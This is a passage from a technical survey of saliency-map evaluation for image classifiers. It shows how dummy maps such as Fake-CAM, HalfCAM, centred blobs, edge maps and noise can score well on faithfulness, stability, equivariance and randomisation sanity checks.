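| Grad-CAM | 66.42 | 5.92 | 69.20 | 15.65 | 53.52 |
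| Grad-CAM++ | 32.88 | 20.10 | 89.34 | 26.33 | 75.65 |
| Score-CAM | 26.13 | 24.75 | 93.83 | 20.27 | 81.66 |

Fake-CAM's Average Drop was between 0.15% and 0.38% on the six networks, while the lowest for any real method was 5.37%. Its Average Increase was between 42% and 48%, about what chance would give. Blackening one corner pixel slightly raises or lowers the confidence, and Average Increase counts any rise as a full success.

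In the paper's table, Fake-CAM beats the real methods on both scores for four of the six networks. For the other two, Score-CAM has the higher Average Increase (47.93 against 43.98 on ResNet-101, and 47.70 against 42.43 on ResNeXt-101), while Fake-CAM does better on the other score. This contradicts the paper's statement that Fake-CAM beat the real methods on both scores for every network.

### A combined score and a way round it

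Poppi and colleagues responded by combining Average Drop with two other scores. Coherency is the correlation between the original map and the map that the same explainer produces for the masked image, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Complexity is the sum of the map's values, which has to be divided by the number of pixels for the formula to work. The combined score, Average DCC or ADCC, is the harmonic mean:

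ADCC = 3 / (1/Coherency + 1/(1 − Complexity) + 1/(1 − Average Drop))

Coherency is a kind of stability score in which the change to the input is masking, and Fake-CAM gets a perfect 100 on it. Fake-CAM's ADCC is still near zero because of Complexity. Only one of the map's 224 × 224 = 50,176 pixels is dark, so 1 − Complexity is about 0.00002. ADCC is the harmonic mean of three terms, so it can't exceed three times the smallest one. This limits it to 0.006%, which is printed as 0.01.

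The choice of mean matters. An ordinary average of the same three terms would give Fake-CAM 66.6 on VGG-16 and Grad-CAM only 62.4.

A constant map can also be set below full brightness. In *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026) tried HalfCAM, which has a value of 0.5 everywhere except for one pixel set to 0 and another set to 1. Those two pixels probably keep rescaling from changing the other values. Masking an image with HalfCAM produces a dimmer copy, which a network can often still recognise. On 1,000 ImageNet images and four networks, HalfCAM's Average Drop and ADCC were comparable with those of real methods.

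HalfCAM has a coherency of 1 and a complexity of 0.5. If dimming the image did not lower the model's confidence, HalfCAM's ADCC would be 3 / (1 + 2 + 1) = 0.75, about the same as Grad-CAM++ in the table above. With an Average Drop of 20%, it would still be 0.71.

(Domeniconi and colleagues print a different formula for Average Drop, dividing by o instead of y. A fall from 0.9 to 0.3 would then be a drop of 200%, which would make one term of ADCC negative, so this is probably a misprint.)

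### Average Gain and the inverted mask

Another fix is to replace Average Increase with Average Gain, which *Opti-CAM* (Zhang, Torres and colleagues, 2023) introduced. Average Gain measures how much the network's confidence improves when the network is given the masked image instead of the full one (*JAFAR*, 2025). A rise from 0.800 to 0.801 counts as much as any other rise in Average Increase but adds almost nothing to Average Gain, so Fake-CAM should score close to 0 on the new metric.

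This deals with the coin tosses, but Average Drop is still as easy to beat as before. Average Gain also favours Opti-CAM, the method it was introduced with. Opti-CAM chooses the weights of its grids to give the masked image the highest possible class score, which is nearly what Average Gain measures. A high gain therefore shows that Opti-CAM found a mask that helps the score, but not that the network relied on those pixels in the original image.

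*CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) repeats the warning about Fake-CAM but still uses Average Increase as one of its three main scores, alongside ADCC and Average Drop in Deletion. Average Drop in Deletion inverts the mask to hide what the map marks as important, then measures how far the confidence falls, with a larger fall counting as better. Inverting Fake-CAM blacks out everything but one corner pixel, so the confidence should fall sharply and Fake-CAM should get a nearly perfect score. HalfCAM would score worse, since inverting 0.5 gives 0.5 and the network would receive the same dimmed image as before. ADCC ranks the two maps the other way, giving HalfCAM a good score and Fake-CAM a poor one.

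### Tests that use only the order of the pixels

How bright a map is doesn't affect its deletion and insertion scores. The deletion test removes pixels from the full image, starting with the highest-scoring, and the insertion test adds them in the same order to a blank or blurred image. Each test's score is the area under the curve of the class probability as pixels are removed or added. A good map has a low deletion score, because the probability drops sharply early on, and a high insertion score.

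A uniform map doesn't rank pixels, so the software's rule for ties sets their order, perhaps row by row. In Fake-CAM, all pixels but one are tied. In Poppi and colleagues' results, it had the worst deletion score on all six networks, with 32.87 on VGG-16 against 8.82 to 11.59 for the real methods. It also had the worst insertion score on five networks, but on VGG-16 its insertion score of 35.70 beat three of the five real methods, including Grad-CAM at 19.56.

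These results concern a map with no pattern. A centred blob ranks the pixels, so the tests would remove or reveal the middle of the picture first, where the object usually is. The blob would probably do better than Fake-CAM on both tests.

ROAD, the score that Domeniconi and colleagues prefer to Average Drop, removes the top 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of pixels, then separately removes the same percentages from the bottom, and averages the differences in confidence. For a random ranking the two removals are equivalent, so the differences should average about 0. In their tests, ROAD gave low scores to HalfCAM, random noise and a map of ones with a single zero. They did not test a centred blob, which could get a positive score because removing the middle of an image usually lowers confidence more than removing the edges.

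### Random and edge maps

Two other dummy methods appear more often in these tests. Kapishnikov, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2019), in *XRAI*, included both a random map and an edge map in a variant of insertion. They started from a blurred image and sharpened the highest-scoring areas first. At each stage they recorded the network's accuracy and its confidence relative to the original image. They plotted both against the size of the compressed image file, a rough measure of how much information the picture contains. The areas under those curves were:

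| Map | ResNet-50, accuracy | ResNet-50, confidence | Inception, accuracy | Inception, confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XRAI | 0.728 | 0.749 | 0.727 | 0.720 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.727 | 0.760 | 0.724 | 0.703 |
| Edges | 0.552 | 0.473 | 0.514 | 0.403 |
| Gradient | 0.532 | 0.521 | 0.543 | 0.480 |
| Integrated Gradients, black reference | 0.527 | 0.515 | 0.576 | 0.530 |
| Random | 0.473 | 0.445 | 0.401 | 0.278 |
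| Gradient times input | 0.392 | 0.315 | 0.409 | 0.298 |

XRAI and Grad-CAM score far better than both dummy maps, but the older methods do not. On ResNet-50, the edge map has a better accuracy score than the gradient map and Integrated Gradients, and gradient times input does worse than a random map on both scores. Kapishnikov and colleagues suggest that edges do well when a single object fills most of the picture, since nearly all the edges then belong to it.

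An edge map can even score best if the test removes the least important pixels first. Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, compared four explainers and a Sobel edge map on the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, using one network with 86% accuracy. They used metrics rather than rely on axioms because even a uniform map satisfies several of the published axioms, including continuity.

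When the highest-scoring pixels were removed first, gradient times input or SHAP did best, depending on the fill-in value. When the lowest-scoring pixels were removed first, which should do little damage if the map is good, the edge map and an explainer called deep Taylor decomposition did best, while gradient times input and SHAP did worse than random.

Tomsett and colleagues give two reasons for the reversal. Edge-like maps rank large patches of plain colour lowest, and replacing those patches with the average colour destroys little information. Gradient times input and SHAP also produce negative scores, so the test first replaces the pixels with the most negative scores, not those with scores near zero.

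They then checked whether each metric ranked the explainers in the same order from one image to the next, using Krippendorff's alpha:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means that a metric ranks the explainers the same way for every image, and 0 means that the rankings agree no more than they would by chance. Researchers often treat anything below 0.65 as unreliable. The highest alpha was 0.48 and the lowest was 0.04. The highest fell to 0.37 without the edge map, because the metric placed that map near the bottom more consistently than it ranked the real explainers. A metric can therefore rank a dummy low fairly reliably and still be poor at choosing between real explainers.

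A correlation reported by Tomsett and colleagues suggests why. For SHAP, the damage from removing the top pixels correlated at 0.77 across images with the damage from removing the bottom ones. Large damage is a good result in the first test and a bad one in the second, so the two tests largely contradicted each other. Some images are probably easier to disrupt, whichever pixels are removed. Tomsett and colleagues stress that they tested a single model and that their numbers may not carry over to others.

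### Removing pixels and retraining

The unfamiliar look of half-erased images can also distort these tests. In an insertion test by Li and colleagues, the probability of "aeroplane" rose from close to zero to nearly one when a few more pixels were added to a partly filled image. Such a jump may have little to do with how important those pixels are.

*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) measured the problem with a random map. Replacing a random 90% of the pixels in each ImageNet picture with the average colour reduced a ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.68% to 0.5%. A new network trained on pictures damaged in the same way reached 63.53%, so most of the drop came from the unfamiliar look of the images rather than from lost information.

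Their test, ROAR (remove and retrain), applies this to every explainer. It removes the highest-scoring pixels from all training and test images, trains new networks from scratch and measures their accuracy. A larger fall in accuracy indicates a better explainer. In a trial with 16 artificial features, four of them informative, the researchers ranked the features in exactly the wrong order. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, which made the ranking look good, but with retraining it held until 75% of the features were gone, which showed that the ranking was wrong.

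The table shows accuracy after retraining with 90% of the pixels removed, averaged over five networks. Birdsnap contains photographs of birds, and Food 101 contains photographs of dishes. VarGrad works like SmoothGrad but takes the variance of the gradients instead of their average.

| Map used to remove pixels | ImageNet | Birdsnap | Food 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None removed | 76.68 | 66.65 | 84.54 |
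| Random | 63.53 | 38.12 | 68.37 |
| Sobel edges | 65.94 | 44.33 | 69.58 |
| Gradient | 66.75 | 56.08 | 78.36 |
| Integrated Gradients | 68.20 | 60.30 | 80.87 |
| Integrated Gradients with SmoothGrad | 69.77 | 64.54 | 82.90 |
| VarGrad | 10.41 | 9.23 | 15.69 |

The gradient map and Integrated Gradients do worse than both dummies on all three collections. SmoothGrad improves stability but makes Integrated Gradients do even worse. Hooker and colleagues say that the basic explainers lost to random maps at every level of removal, but in their full results, Guided Backpropagation beat the random map on all three collections when they removed only 10% of the pixels.

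The comparison may be unfair to real explainers. According to *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019), a retrained network can use the positions of the missing pixels as a cue. If a map marks a bird accurately, removing the marked pixels may leave a bird-shaped hole, a clue that the gaps left by a random map don't contain. This could help explain how a network recognised bird species with 64.54% accuracy after losing the 90% of pixels that were supposed to matter most.

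A constant map wouldn't leave one either, and it could remove more useful information than random removal, which leaves pixels scattered over the whole picture from which a network can infer a good deal. A fixed map that gave its highest scores to a large central square would leave only a frame about six pixels wide around a 224-pixel image. Hooker and colleagues didn't test such a map, but accuracy would probably fall far below 63.53%, and the map would rank above the gradient and Integrated Gradients under ROAR. The same effect may partly explain VarGrad's lead, since they observe that VarGrad seems to remove whole objects while the weaker methods remove pixels spread more widely.

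### Choosing a faithfulness score as a safeguard

Adding a faithfulness score to a stability score protects against constant maps only if the faithfulness score rejects them, whatever their pattern. Average Drop does not, and Fake-CAM, whose map never changes, would rank first on both scores. Deletion would have detected Fake-CAM on all six networks. But a score that rejects a flat map may still accept a patterned one, as monotonicity did with Stassin and colleagues' centred blob on one dataset.

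## Stability scores that take the model's behaviour into account

Researchers can make the stability score itself depend on the model's behaviour, instead of adding a faithfulness score. Agarwal and colleagues' relative scores do this only to avoid penalising maps that change when the model's behaviour changes, so a constant map keeps its perfect score. Romain Xu-Darme and colleagues went further in *On the stability, correctness and plausibility of visual explanation methods*, redefining stability as similar maps for similar model behaviour rather than for similar inputs.

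### Two predictions at the midpoint

Their score, Local Surrogate Stability, treats a map as a list of slopes. If each entry of E(x) gives the rate at which the output rises with one feature, the map predicts the output at any nearby point p:

prediction from x at p = f(x) + E(x) · (p − x)

The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. For an image, f is the raw score of the class the network predicted for the original image.

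To compare x with an altered copy x′, take the point m halfway between them. Predict the output at m from x, using E(x), and again from x′, using E(x′). If both maps describe the model well, the predictions should agree. The score is the largest disagreement relative to distance:

Local Surrogate Stability at x = the maximum of |prediction from x at m − prediction from x′ at m| / ‖x − x′‖ over x′ within distance r of x

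Lower is better. For the earlier example, f = x1 · x2 at (1, 2) and (1.1, 2), the midpoint is (1.05, 2):

| Map | Prediction from (1, 2) | Prediction from (1.1, 2) | Difference ÷ 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 2.1 | 2.1 | 0 |
| Constant (0.5, 0.5) | 2.025 | 2.175 | 1.5 |
| All zeros | 2 | 2.2 | 2 |

This reverses the Lipschitz ratio's ranking, which put both constant maps ahead of the gradient map.

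Rearranging the formula shows what it measures. The disagreement at the midpoint equals

|(E(x) + E(x′))/2 · (x′ − x) − [f(x′) − f(x)]|

This score compares the average of the two maps with the actual change in output, not the maps with each other, so despite its name it is closer to a faithfulness test. The errors in two wrong maps can cancel out. In the example, maps of (3, 1) at the first input and (1, 1.1) at the second would also score 0. But the score takes the maximum over many neighbours, and the errors are unlikely to cancel at all of them.

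### When a constant map is right

In a linear model f(x) = w · x + b, the gradient map is w at every input, and the output changes by w · (x′ − x) between inputs x and x′. The gradient map predicts this change correctly, so it scores 0. Any other constant map c is off by (c − w) · (x′ − x). The largest value of this error divided by the distance between the inputs is ‖c − w‖, so the score of c is its distance from w.

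The score therefore doesn't penalise an explanation just for being constant. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) uses linear models as a sanity check because their correct attributions are known by design. Local Surrogate Stability passes that check, but the non-triviality condition in Sengupta and colleagues' theorems fails it.

In a nonlinear model, a constant map can be correct at one input and wrong at another. The map (2, 1) is the correct gradient of x1 · x2 at (1, 2), and its score there is at most r/2. At (1, 50), raising x1 by 0.1 raises the output by 5, but the map predicts an increase of 0.2, which gives a score of 48. Researchers have to test varied inputs to detect such a map.

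The score also treats the map's values as slopes, but Integrated Gradients returns slopes multiplied by the change from the reference input. For f(x) = 3x and a reference of 0, its map is 6 at x = 2 and 6.3 at x = 2.1. The average, 6.15, predicts a rise of 0.615 where the output rises by 0.3, so the score is 3.15. An all-zero map scores 3, so the correct explanation gets a worse score than an empty one unless the researcher first converts it back to slopes.

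### The test on 50 photographs

Xu-Darme and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on Salicon, a collection of photographs with records of where people looked, and tested nine explainers on 50 Salicon test images. Two of the explainers were dummy methods. Fake-CAM was the nearly all-ones map from the masking tests, and the centre map was a 7 × 7 grid with 1 in the middle cell and 0 in the rest, enlarged to the size of the image.

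They made 50 altered copies of each image in two ways. In uniform sampling they added random noise up to a distance of 250, about the same as switching one pixel from white to black. The average distance they report is 306, probably because they rounded the pixel values to whole numbers afterwards. In adversarial sampling they followed the gradient downhill from the original to lower the class score.

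| Explainer | Lipschitz, uniform | Lipschitz, adversarial | Local Surrogate Stability, uniform | Local Surrogate Stability, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake-CAM | 0.00 | 0.00 | 3.70 | 3.18 |
| Centre map | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.61 | 1.42 |
| FEM | 6.43 | 58.38 | 0.59 | 1.30 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 9.05 | 26.35 | 0.21 | 1.29 |
| ML-FEM | 1.86 | 8.20 | 0.09 | 0.63 |
| SmoothGrad | 2.99 | 38.77 | 0.00 | 0.59 |
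| Grad-CAM | 0.01 | 1.79 | 0.00 | 0.59 |
| Gradient | 0.64 | 10.51 | 0.00 | 0.39 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.90 | 8.99 | 0.00 | 0.24 |

Both dummies drop from first place on the Lipschitz score to last on the new one. Fake-CAM does far worse than everything else, but the centre map does only slightly worse than FEM, a real method that builds its map from the network's convolutional features. The uniform scores of FEM and the centre map differ by 0.02, while the scores for individual images have standard deviations of 0.12 and 0.16. FEM returns the same map whichever class a user wants explained, so it may be a poor guide to the slopes of one class score. Even so, a researcher couldn't use this score to tell FEM from a fixed map.

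The new score ranked the seven real explainers in the same order as Causal Local Explanation, a faithfulness metric that measures how well one map predicts the model's output nearby. This is unsurprising given the rearranged formula, because the two metrics compute the same error for a pair of inputs whenever the map is the same for both. Xu-Darme and colleagues present the new score's closer agreement with faithfulness metrics as a strength (an average rank correlation of 0.73, against 0.49 for the Lipschitz score). The overlap also means that a paper reporting both the new score and Causal Local Explanation has less independent evidence than it seems to.

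In a third kind of test, the centre map had a correlation of 0.35 with the human gaze maps, higher than that of five of the seven real explainers.

### The nearly empty map

An all-zero map predicts no change, so its score is the change in the model's output divided by the distance. That score was 2 in the two-input example, the worst in the table, but it can be very small for a real image.

A 256 × 256 colour image has 196,608 values. If the gradient at that image has length L, a step in the steepest direction changes the output at a rate of L. A step in a random direction is almost perpendicular to the gradient and typically changes the output at a rate of L/√196,608, or L/443. The largest rate among 50 random steps is about 2.5 times that, which is less than 1% of L. Uniform sampling therefore gives an empty map a score close to 0.

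The published results fit this pattern. Grad-CAM and SmoothGrad produce very different maps, yet both score 0.00 with uniform sampling and 0.59 with adversarial sampling, with the same standard deviation of 0.69. The values in both maps were probably so small that the scores depended almost entirely on the model's own slope. If that slope was about 0.59, the largest of 50 random steps would give a score of about 0.003, which rounds to the printed 0.00. However, SmoothGrad's high Lipschitz scores are hard to reconcile with a nearly empty map, so the software may have scaled the maps differently for the two metrics.

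If this reading is right, an all-zero map would have tied with Grad-CAM under both kinds of sampling. It would also have scored better than FEM, ML-FEM and Guided Backpropagation, even when the test used adversarial copies.

By the same arithmetic, Fake-CAM probably did badly because its values are large. A map of 196,608 ones has a length of 443, so a typical random step gives it a score of about 1, and the largest of 50 gives about 2.5, the same order of magnitude as the reported 3.70. Dividing Fake-CAM or the centre map by 1,000 would bring its uniform score close to 0. Adversarial sampling would still penalise the shrunken map for the model's slope, which is a good reason to prefer adversarial sampling.

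Dividing the disagreement by the change in output instead of the distance would also help, because an all-zero map accounts for none of the change and would score exactly 1 on every pair. Xu-Darme and colleagues use this kind of denominator in a companion faithfulness score, Local Relative Correctness, and add a small constant to avoid dividing by zero. Under uniform sampling, the score's printed averages match those of Causal Local Explanation for all nine explainers. The denominator must therefore have been close to 1, so the constant was probably much larger than the changes in output.

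### Comparing maps only when the prediction stays the same

Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar (2026), in *Feature Attribution Stability Suite*, use the model to decide which pairs of inputs to compare. They argue that a map explains a particular prediction, so a changed map is no fault if the prediction changed too. Their benchmark, FASS, alters each image in five ways: a 15° rotation, a 20-pixel shift, brighter pixels, random noise and JPEG compression. It discards every pair for which the network's top class changed. (They present this filter as new to stability benchmarks, but Agarwal and colleagues' scores already included only neighbours with the same predicted class.)

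For the remaining pairs, FASS averages three measures of similarity:

FASS = (SSIM + (rank correlation + 1)/2 + overlap) / 3

The overlap is the number of entries in the top 100 of both maps, divided by the number in the top 100 of either.

A patterned constant map gets 1 on all three and therefore a perfect FASS of 1. On ImageNet, Grad-CAM scored highest of the four real explainers, at 0.722, and LIME lowest, at 0.332. The filter can't lower a constant map's score, and it discards the pairs most useful for exposing such a map, those in which the decision changed and the map should have changed too.

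Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar acknowledge that "identical but incorrect attributions will score highly" and suggest measuring faithfulness alongside stability.

FASS even gives constant maps an advantage over correct ones when the image is rotated or shifted, because it compares the new map with the original pixel by pixel without first moving the original to match. Suppose the 100 highest values form a spot less than 20 pixels wide on a dog's face. If the dog moves 20 pixels to the right and the spot correctly follows, the overlap is 0. The benchmark's finding that geometric changes disturb maps more than changes in brightness or noise (average scores of 0.497 and 0.557) may partly result from this missing alignment.

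It is unclear how many pairs passed the filter. The paper gives an average of 63.3% on ImageNet, but the highest rates it reports for each of the five alterations, across all networks and datasets, average only 40.8%.

### Moving the map along with the image

Crabbé and van der Schaar (2023), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Interpretability Methods through Explanation Invariance and Equivariance*, include the missing step. They start with a model whose output stays exactly the same under a set of symmetries, such as shifts of an image or a new order for the points in a 3D scan. For each symmetry g, they compare the map for the transformed input gx with the map for x in two ways:

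invariance at x = the average cosine similarity of E(gx) and E(x) over all g

equivariance at x = the average cosine similarity of E(gx) and gE(x) over all g

Here gE(x) is the original map, transformed in the same way as the image. If a heartbeat moves later in a recording, the highlight should move with it. Crabbé and van der Schaar therefore use equivariance for explanation maps and invariance for other kinds of explanation, such as a list of the most influential training examples.

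Any constant map gets a perfect invariance score. On equivariance, the result depends on the map's pattern. The function x1 · x2 doesn't change when its inputs trade places, so its symmetries are the swap and doing nothing. At (1, 2) the scores are:

| Map | Invariance | Equivariance |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.90 | 1 |
| Constant (0.8, 0.2) | 1 | 0.74 |
| Constant (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 1 |

The test catches the lopsided constant map but not the uniform one, because moving a uniform map doesn't change it.

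A cyclic shift moves an image so that pixels leaving one side re-enter on the other. Averaged over all such shifts, the equivariance of a constant map is the square of its mean value divided by the mean of its squared values. A map that is 1 on a quarter of the frame and 0 elsewhere scores 0.25, low enough that a reader would notice. Fake-CAM, with one dark pixel out of 50,176, scores 0.99998. Adding a large number to every pixel of a map that shows a centred blob would also push its score towards 1.

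The choice of symmetry also matters. Crabbé and van der Schaar test two of their image collections with rotations and reflections. A round blob in the centre looks the same after either, but not after a shift, so testing with shifts would detect it. But an edge filter follows cyclic shifts perfectly without using the network, so high equivariance doesn't show that a map depends on the model.

Crabbé and van der Schaar found that real explainers with random reference inputs or fill-in values, such as GradientSHAP, were not reliably equivariant. They proved that gradient-based explainers are equivariant if the model is exactly invariant, the symmetry only rearranges the features, and the symmetry leaves any reference input unchanged. When they tested networks that were only nearly invariant, the equivariance of the gradients dropped sharply, and they warned against assuming that equivariance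 declines in proportion to the model's invariance.

They also offer a way to make any explanation invariant, by averaging E(gx) over all the symmetries. They tested this on concept-based explanations, for which invariance is the right goal. The same averaging would destroy an explanation map. An equivariant map moves with the image, so averaging it over every cyclic shift leaves a uniform map. In the two-input example, the gradient maps (2, 1) and (1, 2) average to (1.5, 1.5).

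*HiLRP* (2026) reports a more informative version of the test, using its method for explaining vision transformers by passing relevance back through the network. The test shifted images by multiples of the window size of one such transformer, Swin-T, whose own computations drifted by about 0.07. HiLRP's maps kept a rank correlation of about 0.90, compared with 0.41 to 0.61 for gradient maps. Consistency fell as the network's drift grew, which the paper takes as a sign that the maps follow the model and not just the image. This drop is better evidence of that than the 0.90 correlation, because an edge map would not be expected to change with the network's drift.

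Equivariance can also be used as a training signal, but this again risks rewarding flat maps. Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition*, warn that two maps can agree after a flip or rotation even though the network relies on different parts of the image. They blame the limited faithfulness of the maps used in earlier training methods, such as Grad-CAM. They instead search for a small set of regions that is enough to support the prediction. They train only on images that the network classifies correctly and confidently and for which the selected area is small enough, so a map that covers everything can't become a target. On one vision transformer, their attribution stability measure rose from 0.14 to 0.27, while accuracy fell by 0.28 percentage points.

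### Adding features to a selection

The last design tests whether the model's prediction changes, instead of comparing maps. In *Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions with Multiplicative Smoothing*, Xue, Alur and Wong (2023) convert each map into a selection that marks features in the explanation with 1 and the rest with 0. They mask the unselected features and record the network's prediction. The selection is stable if revealing more features never changes that prediction. In one of their examples, the network predicts "goldfish" from the selected quarter of a photograph, but "axolotl" when one more patch is revealed.

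Stability here depends on both the model and the selected features, so a fixed selection can fail. Selecting every feature always passes because no features remain to add, so the prediction can't change. Xue and colleagues point out that this constant explanation is "trivially stable" for every input, but object that it isn't concise.

Checking every possible addition is usually impractical, because with k unselected features there are 2^k of them. Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, estimate a rate instead:

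stability rate at radius r = the share of all ways to add up to r features that leave the prediction unchanged

One can estimate how often feature additions preserve the prediction by sampling them at random. Estimating this rate to within ε with probability at least 1 − δ takes ln(2/δ) / (2ε²) samples. For an error of 0.05 and 95% confidence, that is 738 samples, however many features the image has.

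An explainer that selects every feature gets a stability rate of 1 at any radius. Jin and colleagues rule this out in their experiments by fixing the selection at 25% of the features. They divide each image into a 14 × 14 grid of patches, so every explainer selects 49 of the 196. On image networks, LIME and SHAP had the highest stability rates, and all the explainers beat a random selection. On a language model, the explainers were harder to tell apart.

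Constant maps can still meet the size limit. For example, a map that always selects the central 7 × 7 block also selects exactly 49 patches, and in many photographs that block would cover most of the object. Jin and colleagues didn't test this map, but it could well beat the random selection, whose patches are scattered across the frame.

A selection can also be stable when the network classifies the masked image differently from the full one, because the stability rate compares predictions only with the prediction for the masked image. An explainer that selected nothing would give the network a blank image, and revealing two or three patches might rarely change the prediction. Xue and colleagues define a separate condition, consistency, which requires the masked and full images to get the same class. Their strictest form of stability implies consistency, because adding all the remaining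 features restores the full image, but stability at a small radius does not.

The model can become trivial too. Both papers make classifiers more stable by averaging their predictions over randomly masked copies of the input, keeping each feature with probability λ. At λ = 0 every copy is blank, so the classifier always gives the same answer and every selection is perfectly stable. Jin and colleagues found that keeping at least half the features often improved stability with little loss of accuracy, while the heavier masking in the earlier work reduced accuracy more.

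Xue and colleagues also describe a procedure that adds features in order of their scores until the selection is consistent and reaches a required level of stability. Explainers can then be compared by how many features they need. An explainer that gives the network nothing useful until the whole image is visible would need all of them.

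## Tests that require the map to change

In randomisation tests, unlike stability tests, a map scores well if it changes. Researchers keep the image fixed and change the model or the class to be explained. A constant map always fails because it stays the same.

### Scrambling the weights

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) computed a trained network's map for one image. They replaced the weights of the last layer with random numbers, computed a new map for the same image and compared the two. Then they randomised the next layer down as well, and continued until the whole network was untrained. For Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, this took 17 steps. In another version, they randomised one layer at a time and left the others intact.

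They compared the maps using SSIM, rank correlation and a correlation of local edge directions. To see what a low score looks like, they also compared unrelated maps. SSIM was about 0.0002 for two independent noise maps and about 0.0003 for a gradient map and noise.

Gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed with the weights, so both methods passed. Guided Backpropagation, which sets negative gradients to zero at every ReLU on the way back through the network, failed. So did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the Guided Backpropagation map by the Grad-CAM map. In one example, a network estimated children's ages from X-rays of their bones, and its Guided Backpropagation map was virtually indistinguishable from the map for a network with completely random weights.

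Part of this result came from a bug in the original code, which kept the guided maps identical when the early layers changed. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) confirmed the bug in *When Explanations Lie*. In their own run, however, Guided Backpropagation gave the same map even after they randomised the last layer, which decides the class, so the method still fails the test.

With Integrated Gradients and gradient times input, a bird's outline remained visible after several blocks of layers were randomized, but the signs of the scores were scrambled almost immediately. Both methods multiply the gradients by the pixel values, so the image stays visible in the map whatever the gradients are. The effect is strongest on handwritten digits, where the background pixels are zero and stay zero in every map.

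### Scrambling the labels

For their other test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. On new images it did no better than guessing. They then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels. If a map for a CT scan looked the same after the network was trained on randomly assigned diagnoses, it couldn't be explaining how the scan relates to the diagnosis.

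Gradient, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM maps changed substantially. Guided Backpropagation's maps changed too, but they still gave positive scores to most of the digit, and a viewer could easily have mistaken them for sensible explanations.

### The edge detector

An edge detector uses neither the weights nor the labels, so it can't pass either test. Adebayo and colleagues showed that its output closely resembled real explanation maps. The most similar maps by SSIM came from Guided Backpropagation and its variants, the same methods that failed the tests.

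This comparison was more informative than one with a centred blob would have been. An edge map differs from image to image and outlines the object, so a viewer who already expects the network to use the object will take the map as confirmation, whereas nobody would mistake the same blob on every photograph for an explanation.

Adebayo and colleagues also explained how a method that does use the network can behave like an edge detector. They considered a network with a single 3 × 3 filter, followed by ReLUs and a sum. The gradient at a pixel depends only on the filter's weights and on which of the nine surrounding ReLUs are on. In a flat area, the same ReLUs are on around every pixel, so every pixel has the same gradient. At an edge, different ReLUs are on, so the edge shows up in the map even if the filter's weights are random.

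A constant map also passes the weight test when it is correct, because a linear model's gradient map is the same for every input but changes when the weights are randomised.

### Switching the class

Sixt and colleagues kept the network fixed and changed the class being explained. Using 200 images, they compared the map for the correct class with the map for a randomly chosen class. The SSIM between the two maps was very close to 1 for one group of methods and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the rest. In one example, a version of LRP produced almost the same map for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel".

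The methods that failed included Guided Backpropagation, deep Taylor decomposition, Excitation Backprop and the commonly used versions of LRP. All of them pass a score back through the network using modified rules instead of the ordinary gradient. Several of these rules use only positive contributions, so at each layer they multiply the scores by a matrix with no negative entries. Sixt and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, a long product of such matrices sends every starting list of scores in the same direction.

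An example with two classes and a simple layer shows the effect. The classes start as the lists (1, 0) and (0, 1), and each layer multiplies them by the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2). After one layer the lists are (2, 1) and (1, 2), and their cosine similarity is 0.8. After two layers they are (5, 4) and (4, 5), and the similarity is 0.976. After three it is 0.997. By the time the scores reach the pixels, they hardly depend on the chosen class. Negative entries in the matrix can prevent this. With rows (1, −1) and (1, 1), the two lists stay perpendicular after any number of layers.

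DeepLIFT, which lets positive and negative contributions mix, was the only method with modified rules that passed. When Sixt and colleagues removed the mixing, it failed too. Contrastive Excitation Backprop, the winner of the pointing game, is sensitive to the class because it introduces negative entries, but it does so only at the last layer. Sixt and colleagues expect it to lose that sensitivity in a network with more fully connected layers at the end.

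These maps vary with the image, because the matrices depend on it, but they are nearly constant across classes. Sixt and colleagues suggest that the problem went unnoticed partly because images in the standard collections usually contain one class of object, so nobody had reason to ask for a map for a second class.

In 2026, *Local Additive Feature Attribution* still used Guided Backpropagation as its example of a failed sanity check. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) accepts that maps from such methods hardly change when the network's weights do. It argues that the maps show which information in the input the network used, and that people misread them as scores of how much each pixel mattered.

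### Noise scores too well

A score that rewards change is as easy to exploit as one that rewards stability. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, showed why, using the formula for SSIM:

SSIM = (2·μ_A·μ_B + C₁) / (μ_A² + μ_B² + C₁) × (2·σ_AB + C₂) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂)

For two patches A and B, μ is the mean, σ² the variance and σ_AB the covariance, which measures whether their values rise and fall together. C₁ and C₂ are small constants. If the patches are unrelated noise, the covariance is 0 and the second fraction is nearly 0. Noise therefore scores close to the best possible without using the model, as random maps did in Stassin and colleagues' study. Binder and colleagues proved similar results for rank correlation and squared distance.

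Gradients in deep ReLU networks behave much like noise, so a gradient map could pass these tests partly because it depends on the weights and partly because it is noisy. The similarity score can't separate the two effects.

Preprocessing can also determine the result. The maps (3, −2) and (−3, 2) are opposites, but they become identical if a researcher takes their absolute values first. Integrated Gradients looks insensitive to the model's weights when researchers take absolute values, but sensitive otherwise. The choice of similarity measure still matters. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) ran the layer-by-layer test on a new image classifier and found the classifier's maps more similar under Pearson correlation than under rank correlation.

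### When the map should not change much

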